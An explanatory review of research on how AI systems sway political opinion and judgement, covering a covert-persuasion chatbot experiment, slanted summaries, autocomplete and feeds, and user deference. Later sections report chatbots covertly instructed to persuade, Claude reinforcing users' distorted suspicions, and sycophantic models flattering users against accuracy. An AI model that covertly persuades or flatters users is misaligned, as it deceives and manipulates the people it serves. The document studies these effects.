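The experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers paid participants for regular use and added the economics features to create opportunities for persuasion. They also studied only one issue, on which opinions should be easy to change. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, as research on campaign contact suggests.

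Other features of the study probably made the effect smaller. The instruction was mild, and the researchers only added it to the model's standing instructions. A company could also have the model draw on slanted sources or train it to persuade. Such training made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for a month, whereas some people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded.

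Fewer than one in a thousand people who were invited enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters generally. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long the covert effect lasted.

A stronger push would be easier to notice, as xAI found when Grok started raising South African politics in unrelated conversations. Even with the mild instruction, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 standard deviations on each question. They also said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as the other groups and trusted it just as much.

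Velez and colleagues also argue that independent auditors could catch a covert campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers. This is a reasonable safeguard against a sudden change in instructions, but it would work less well against a slant present from the start, because auditors would have no earlier answers for comparison.

A one-point shift could still matter in a close contest. Among a million voters who opposed a ballot measure, it would gain the measure 10,000 votes, though the experiment's range runs from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000. The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a hidden instruction could easily swing most users, but much weaker evidence against the argument that small effects add up.

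### What a campaign would pay

A campaign that has no popular chatbot of its own has to pay people to talk to one. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per vote, based on three ways of recruiting people. The paper appeared in a journal in 2026, but its estimates rely on a December 2024 experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old.

The calculation divides the cost of one contact by the share of people it lastingly persuades. About 5 percentage points of a conversation's effect remained after five weeks, so the campaign has to pay for about 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter.

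| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through advertisements offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

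Almost all of the chatbot's cost is recruitment, since running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Cheaper models would therefore hardly change the result, but if a current model had twice the lasting effect, each of the first three figures would halve. The cheapest method is also the hardest to expand, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. The researchers estimate that talking to all of them would gain 5,500 votes.

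The estimate of $100 per vote for video is uncertain because of the advertising price it uses, as well as its 1% assumption about real-world effectiveness. Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals told them was typical in the 2024 election. Google's own figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, a vote would cost between $5 and $16, even with the same very pessimistic assumption about effectiveness.

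The researchers also assumed that a chatbot persuades people recruited through an advertisement as well as it persuades paid survey participants. But in the transcripts, people who came through Meta seemed to them less persuadable or less willing to engage. If a conversation with these people were half as effective, the $74 cost would rise to $147, so the comparison can't show which method is cheaper.

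Campaigns now also start conversations with voters by text message. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and exchange personalised texts with thousands of potential voters at once. The bots also record what each voter wants from a representative. Voters don't have to open a chatbot or bring up politics, but they do have to reply, and the cost per vote would depend largely on how many do.

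### How often people raise politics

A chatbot is most likely to influence someone's politics when the user brings up the subject. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, published in political scientist Andrew Hall's newsletter Free Systems, uses data that Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude and ranked 66th of 189 topics, about as common as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

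Elections increase this share. In the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5% in May. The share barely moved in 22 states with later primaries. The difference between the two groups implies that the primaries raised the share by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small number, but chance is an unlikely explanation because only two of the 210 topics tested rose more in those states relative to the others. The true effect may be larger, because Google searches for "primary election" were already climbing there in April. Free Systems projected from the increase in Oregon, where turnout was high, that politics would reach about 0.7% of conversations around the November election.

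Anthropic later analysed 250,000 US conversations from the last full week of September. Velez and colleagues cite the results and also counted conversations about the midterms on their own platform.

| Conversations counted, 2026 | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude, politics as the main topic, April and May | about 0.5% |
| Claude, elections or voting, September | 0.51% |
| Claude, requests for a voting recommendation, September | 0.01% |
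| Claude, anything touching on politics, public policy or social issues, September | 5.75% |
| Experimental platform, the midterms, August and September | 0.74% |

The broad September figure, 5.75%, is about eleven times the narrow one, 0.51%, because it includes conversations that touch on public policy, while the narrow one counts only those about elections or voting. If a student wanted help with an essay on the minimum wage, or a shop owner asked how tariffs would affect prices, the broad figure would include the conversation and the narrow one would not. The spring data put each conversation under one main topic, so they would probably count the student's under homework and the shop owner's under business.

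The narrow figures suit a chatbot that advises people how to vote. The broad figure is better for estimating how often a provider could covertly slant answers, since an answer about tariffs could be slanted as easily as one about a candidate. On the experimental platform, everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion, so a provider would have many more chances to promote an economic cause than a view on abortion.

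Claude's users may also not be typical of chatbot users. Evertune, a company that sells data on chatbots' answers, estimates in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that 70 to 85% of people who asked a chatbot about the parties or the midterms in August did so on ChatGPT. In its panel of users, prompts about Republicans or Democrats outnumbered prompts about the midterms by about 16 to one.

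A small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have 80 in eight weeks. If one conversation in 200 were about elections and these were spread evenly across users, a third of such users would have at least one in that time. With the broad definition, nearly all of them would. In reality the conversations are concentrated among people who follow politics closely, so the true shares are lower. Those people also tend to have the firmest opinions.

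### Voters who ask, and the 2026 midterms

In surveys, a noticeable minority of voters report consulting chatbots about elections. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote. According to Tech Policy Press, nearly 5% of voters said before Britain's local elections in May 2026 that they had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so.

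The American figures were lower than some had expected. In a May 2026 poll reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October only 8% of US adults said they were using them for information about the midterms. The polls are hard to compare because the first measured registered voters' plans and the second measured current use among all adults. The October poll would also have missed some people who first turned to chatbots in the last two weeks before the election.

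Of the people in the October survey who asked chatbots about the election, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That 40% is about 3% of all U.S. adults, or some eight million people. Some of them may have wanted a list of issues to consider rather than the name of a candidate.

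Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), he recalls that it had once refused to discuss politics. This time it said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

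Some chatbots went further and recommended candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer had already described Claude advising a Los Angeles voter to choose the incumbent mayor, and McQue found chatbots recommending candidates the day before the midterms. A Tech Policy Press writer got advice on candidates from several chatbots after telling them very little. These cases show that the companies' safeguards are uneven, but not how often chatbots recommend a candidate or whether the advice changed anyone's vote.

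The eight-week experiment doesn't answer that question either. Its final survey closed on 1 October, a month before the vote, and it tested unsolicited remarks. A voter who asks a chatbot about a county race wants an answer and may not have an opinion yet. Research on campaigns has found larger effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where conditions are similar, so a chatbot's recommendation in a county race could well have more influence than a covert remark about basic income. This is an inference from other kinds of campaigning, however, and in the California experiment with the official voter guide, the chatbot had no clear effect on how people voted.

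A chatbot may also strengthen the view a voter already has. Johnson told ChatGPT about his political beliefs before using it to compare candidates, and he called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that suits the user's leanings, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". A study that measured only whether voters switched sides would miss this effect, even though greater confidence could make someone more likely to vote.

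The fear that chatbots would leave voters misinformed has more evidence against it. The AI Security Institute randomly assigned 2,858 people in Britain to research political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be more persuasive. But the participants were researching immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, on which there is plenty of reliable material. CyberScoop reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources do. In a minor local race, those may be the only good sources.

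## How feeds, summaries and suggestions sway people without intent

The chatbot in the basic-income experiment had a hidden instruction to persuade. Most AI systems have no such instruction, but they still choose what to show people and how to word it, and those choices can favour one side. Suppose a voter asks for a summary of a ballot measure that would borrow money to repair schools. The summary might leave out an argument (selection), mention the cost before the repairs (order), or call the measure a tax increase instead of a repair programme (framing). A voting app might also suggest an answer she can accept with one tap (a default). Any of these could favour one side even if every sentence she reads is true and nobody meant to influence her vote.

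### Where the tilt comes from

A model can pick up a slight bias from its training data and amplify it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers then answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

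The model exaggerated the bias in its training answers because those answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and changed only 3% of them to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it called every set sad. A model that learns nothing useful from the faces does best by always giving the more common answer, which is right 53% of the time.

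Ranking systems can have effects their developers didn't intend when they optimize for the target they were given. Many social media feeds first show the posts a user is most likely to click on or reply to. Suppose 3% of people reply to angry posts and 2% reply to calm ones. A feed that ranked posts purely by expected replies would always put the angry ones on top, even though the company only wanted more replies.

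Search suggestions can also be biased. For an experiment, *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) took 20 gender-biased statements from Google's autocomplete, including the Spanish for "Men suppress their feelings".

### Summaries of history

The clearest test of unintended bias in a chatbot's answers is a Yale study, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read either Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

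| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructed to use a liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, instructed to use a conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. If the four groups were about equal in size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Shu and colleagues also found no effect of the ordinary summaries when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small effects are hard to detect in small groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each political group, which is somewhat at odds with an effect in the whole sample.

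GPT-4o's account left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia may have a tilt of its own, so the comparison also can't show which text was neutral. The result probably isn't limited to these two events, though, because the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, even with a simpler instruction.

The choice of events probably made the effect larger. Daniel Karell, the senior author, told Dolan that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views about them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). Similarly, research on campaigns has found larger effects on ballot measures than on presidential candidates.

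Readers' own politics had a less consistent effect. The conservative summaries had a detectable effect only on conservatives, while the liberal ones moved all three groups. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) reports another experiment, in which people who interacted with a partisan model moved towards its side even when they belonged to the other party.

### Summaries of product reviews

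*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, compared people who read original product reviews with people who read AI summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants considered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original, though they didn't spend any money. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, but it has been widely reported as making shoppers 32% more likely to buy.

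The bigger problem is that the researchers used only cases in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, as they explain in their replies to the paper's reviewers. The experiment therefore shows only how shoppers respond when a summary gets a review badly wrong, not how they respond to AI summaries in general.

Results from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, show how unusual such cases are. The researchers had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labelled each review and each summary positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the changes in each direction gives these shares of all summaries:

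| Model | More favourable than the review | Less favourable than the review | Turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

Only about 4% of summaries turned positive. If each of those raised intended purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries would be about 1.3 points. Summaries that made a review sound worse could cancel out that increase, and for three of the four models they were about as common as those that made it sound better. These models mainly made reviews blander, most often by changing them from positive to neutral.

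Some of the changes may be labelling errors. The labelling model matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were unrelated, it would report a change in about 15% of cases even if the summaries changed nothing, and three of the four models had rates of 14.5% to 16%. The mistakes are probably related, since both texts describe the same product, so false changes should be less common than that. The published paper, which added newer models, reports an average rate of 26% across reviews and news interviews.

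A summary may also be fair even if its sentiment label differs from the review's. In one example, a customer praises a Samsung tablet at length, then complains about its storage and battery and decides to return it. The labelling model labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a careful human might have written much the same summary. A peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. The researchers agreed that they couldn't say whether people would do better, and replied that companies use AI summaries at a scale where human summaries aren't feasible.

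### Answers that replace their sources

A slanted summary matters less if the reader checks the source, but most people using search don't. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and published the results as *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. On visits to results pages with an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time and an ordinary search result 8% of the time, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary.

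The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google showed them more often for full questions, and people may click less after such questions anyway, because a sentence or two can sometimes answer them. Even without a summary, people clicked a result on fewer than one visit in six, so a search page already influenced them largely through its headlines and snippets. An AI summary replaces several competing snippets with a single account, so readers are less likely to notice anything it leaves out.

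### Suggestions while people write

Writing assistants can influence people while they are working out what they think. Early research looked only at the text people wrote. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when predictive text leaned positive and more negative ones when it leaned negative.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, then tested whether the writers' opinions changed as well. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set to argue for one side. Those writers expressed more of the assistant's view in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and their opinions shifted towards it in a survey afterwards.

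*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by members of the same team, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions favouring it ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments, which a third group read before writing. The second experiment recorded people's views weeks beforehand and covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side.

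The suggestions moved opinions by half a point, about as much as one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions of basic income and ten times as much as eight weeks of covert remarks did. The topics differed, and so did the exposure. Unlike the occasional covert remarks, the suggestions appeared throughout the writing and addressed the question the survey would ask, and the survey followed soon after.

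About 30% of the people who received suggestions in the first experiment never accepted one, yet their opinions shifted too. This makes it less likely that people simply inferred their views from words the assistant had written for them. The researchers also consider another explanation, that the suggestions made one side's arguments come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, supports this account. Suggestions drew writers' attention to particular framings, which writers then worked into their own experiences and reasoning. The paper compares this to how news coverage influences which issues the public considers important, but notes that its evidence isn't strictly causal.

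Most participants in the later experiments thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning some of them about the bias beforehand and telling others about it afterwards did not measurably reduce its influence.

The researchers in these experiments slanted the assistant on purpose, so the results show what a slanted assistant could do. The suggestions were also about 24 words long, while an email program typically offers only a few words. *When Stereotypes GTG* notes that longer suggestions seem to affect opinions more. Ordinary autocomplete, where any slant is accidental, is therefore likely to have a smaller effect.

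### Learning from a biased system

People can also pick up a bias from a system that gives no arguments. Glickman and Sharot trained a model to judge faces as sad too often, then had new participants judge 300 sets of faces. Each person answered first, then saw the model's answer and could switch. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people's first answers would drift.

Participants called 50% of the sets "more sad" before working with the model, an average of 56% while working with it, and 61% in the last block. Other groups saw answers from people instead of the model, and the researchers mislabelled the source for some of these groups.

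| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the answers disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9, not distinguishable from zero |

When people disagreed with an answer, they switched to it about twice as often or more if the label led them to think it came from AI. The drift in their own judgement also depended on the answers themselves. The model's answers were more biased than people's, and Glickman and Sharot suggest they were also more consistent, which would make the bias easier to learn.

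The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right, and three simple algorithms gave them feedback. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15 points to 13.5. A biased one that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points after 30 rounds, and about 5 in a longer version. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

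Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator in public use. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men, well above their share of the profession. After seeing some of these pictures, participants more often picked a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who instead saw abstract patterns showed no such change.

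The researchers call this a feedback loop, but their face experiment covered only one pass, from people to a model and back to people. In a full loop, people's newly biased answers would train the next model, which would bias more people. The model performed well with correct labels, so developers could break the loop by using accurate data, but matters of opinion may have no correct labels.

### Believing that AI has predicted you

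An AI system can change a decision without giving any information about the options. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. Participants could take only box B or both boxes. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more than taking only B.

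In the first experiment, 41% of people gave up a sure dollar by taking only box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42 to 45% and 15%. Across both experiments, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.4. No AI had predicted anything, and nobody had told participants the system was accurate.

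Some philosophers consider taking one box rational if the predictor is good enough, because box B probably contains the $3 for someone who takes only that box. For this reason, Naito and Shirado don't call their participants irrational. They also found that people who took one box and people who took two had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The two groups seem to have differed in whether they treated their own choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted.

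The predictions could also become self-fulfilling. In a five-round version, one group faced an AI that always predicted "both boxes", so anyone who took only B got nothing. Over time, more of the group took both. A second group always faced the opposite prediction. Across both groups, the system's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed.

Human experts' predictions have this effect too. When the researchers described everyday choices, such as a job interview or a mobile data coupon, 27% of people gave up the sure gain after an AI prediction, 37% after a human expert's and 11% after none. Participants with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the dollar. However, *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* reports a weak link between knowing more about AI and being less affected by a partisan model.

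### Social media feeds

Feed ranking reaches far more people than these laboratory systems, and researchers have tested it in ordinary use. The largest early experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting users. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes didn't measurably change.

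Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms either up or down. Moving them down made people feel warmer towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people feel colder by about the same amount.

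In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some current questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither group changed its party identification or its feelings towards the other party.

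The last result suggests one reason the Facebook and Instagram experiments found so little. The ranked feed on X led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching the feed off. An experiment that removes a ranking system from long-standing users can't undo what the system has already led them to follow or believe. Guess and colleagues tested only removal, so their results don't show how much the ranking had influenced people when they first joined.

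The experiments also changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, for example by showing people more untrustworthy news but less incivility, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect. The platforms and periods differed too. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its ranked feed may not have been typical.

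None of these experiments can show why a feed favours one political side. X's ranking could favour conservative activists because its owner wants that, because their posts attract more replies, or both, and users would see the same posts in each case.

### Small effects and constant exposure

Researchers often suggest that small effects could add up. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects of AI history summaries "modest" but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how fast each effect fades, which his experiment couldn't measure because participants gave their opinions right after reading the summaries. The later autocomplete experiments also measured only short-term effects.

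How far repeated summaries move someone's opinion depends heavily on how quickly their effect fades. Suppose someone reads one summary a week on the same issue, and each moves her opinion by 0.1 points in the same direction. If a fifth of the accumulated shift fades every week, it will level off at about 0.5 points, but if half fades, it will level off at 0.2. Both figures assume that the tenth summary has as much effect as the first, although by then she may have already read everything in it.

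The best direct evidence on repetition weighs against the idea that its effects build steadily. The weekly surveys in the basic-income experiment showed no sign of a build-up, though many participants rarely or never encountered the argument. The feed experiments involved daily exposure, but they measured most of their effects while people were still using the altered feeds, so they provide more evidence about continued exposure than about whether effects last once it stops. The accounts that X users kept following are an exception, because they keep supplying new posts until the user unfollows them, whereas a change of opinion may fade within weeks.

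Constant exposure also affects society more when different systems lean the same way, but they may do so less often in the future. After Karell's team ran its experiment, xAI announced an encyclopedia written by its chatbot Grok, whose tilt may differ from GPT-4o's.

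## Whether people hand their judgement over to AI

Feeds, summaries and autocomplete influence people who never asked for an opinion, but many people also ask a chatbot what to think or do, and some follow its answer. Whether that is a problem depends on how they use the answer. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city.

| What she does | What it looks like | When it is reasonable |
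|---|---|---|
| Takes advice | She reads the chatbot's points, adds what she knows about her family and decides | Almost always, if she would otherwise have less to go on |
| Defers | She follows its recommendation without checking | When it is more reliable than she is, or a mistake would be easy to undo |
| Depends on it | She can no longer make such decisions without asking | When the tool is always there and a bad answer would do little harm |
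| Loses a skill | After years of asking, she has become worse at weighing such choices | When she no longer needs the skill, even to notice the tool's mistakes |

Deferring to a chatbot is sometimes the best policy. If it gets 80% of some kind of question right and a person gets 60% right, the person does best by always following it, unless they can tell which of its answers are wrong. A decision about a job offer is different, because the right choice depends partly on what the person cares about, and the chatbot has only what they have told it.

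How much someone delegates may matter less than whether they would catch a mistake. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that a person who delegates broadly and takes back control in time may oversee AI better than one who delegates little and checks nothing. Losing a skill can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who rely on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They worry only about losing skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their own values.

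### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment potential. They distinguish three kinds and illustrate them with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest.

| Kind of potential | In the forest example | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot convinces her that the forest is degraded scrubland | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information |
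| Distorted value judgements | Under pressure from the chatbot, she adopts the view that economic needs outweigh wildlife | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot |
| Distorted actions | She sends an official comment it drafted, which doesn't express her view | The user leaves many decisions to the chatbot, in several areas of life |

The severe form of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of the sample, so a chatbot that people use less for programming could have a higher overall rate even if it gave the same personal advice.

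These ratings describe a risk. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, though a good doctor doesn't. To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. The table applies their rates to 100 million conversations, the daily number they assume for a large chatbot.

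| Found in the conversation | Rate | Per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% | about 300,000 |

One person in difficulty could account for dozens of these conversations, so the number of people is smaller than the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. But the models that sorted the conversations also make mistakes, and because these events are so rare, false alarms could make the figures too high.

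The signs of harm were sometimes striking. Some users came to believe that the police or intelligence services were watching them, and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude tended to agree with a suspicion the user already had, and the user came back with a bigger one. It rarely invented the distorted belief itself. Users also typically asked for the verdicts and scripts they received.

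Sharma and colleagues found that these conversations became more common during 2025 in the feedback users submitted, but the rise is hard to explain. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully account for it, because the rate also rose within those topics. Signs of vulnerability increased too, perhaps because people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. A new model alone is an unlikely cause, since the rate rose over several months rather than jumping on a release date.

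For all three kinds, users gave higher approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They also gave higher approval to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Approval was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but users may also approve of conversations that harm them in ways they don't notice.

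### Who directs the work

A second study of Claude conversations is more reassuring. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers, from Stanford's SALT Lab, were one of three outside groups that Anthropic let study its data. They sorted tasks by how much was at stake, from private and easily reversible ones to those where a mistake could have severe legal, financial or public consequences.

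Of the conversations that contained a task, 44% involved consequential work, meaning that it affected other people or was hard to undo, and another 12% were high-stakes. Anthropic summarises this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to rate, so these two groups make up about 37% of all conversations. Legal and financial guidance had the most at stake, with about a quarter of its conversations rated high-stakes.

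In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, while in 18% Claude did the work with little or no human input. That second share was highest for jobs such as making presentations, at 59%, and was only 5% for personal medical questions. Programmers divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 coding sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

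But people can lead a conversation and still hand over their judgement. For example, a man might describe his symptoms, ask several follow-up questions and then do exactly what Claude recommends. Some of the people in Sharma and colleagues' data asked "what should I say?" dozens of times, and a classifier could reasonably count them as leading too. The two studies are therefore consistent. Most people direct what Claude works on, and a small minority appear to let it settle personal questions.

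People were also less likely to use Claude's output unchanged when more was at stake: 21% did so for trivial tasks and 13% for high-stakes ones, though some of them may have edited the text outside the conversation. But people reworked high-stakes output less often than consequential output (52% against 60%) and more often just asked Claude to explain it (21% against 11%). Shao and colleagues describe this as closer scrutiny in their results, but warn in their conclusion that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Asking for an explanation could be either, depending on whether the person can judge the explanation.

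The categories are also uncertain. Shao and colleagues developed each question on ten public conversations, rewording it until the model's labels matched their own on all ten. This is a weak test because they used the same ten conversations to improve the question and to check it.

### Why chatbots flatter their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A common training method encourages it. People choose the better of two answers, and developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people favour agreement even slightly, the chatbot learns to agree more often, whether or not the user is right.

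How strongly this happens depends on the preference model. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 answers to each and selected the ones that scored best. Selecting more strictly barely changed how often the answers were disempowering, so this preference model neither encouraged Claude to give such answers nor discouraged it.

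Chatbots side with their users more than people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

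### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. It made no detectable difference whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI.

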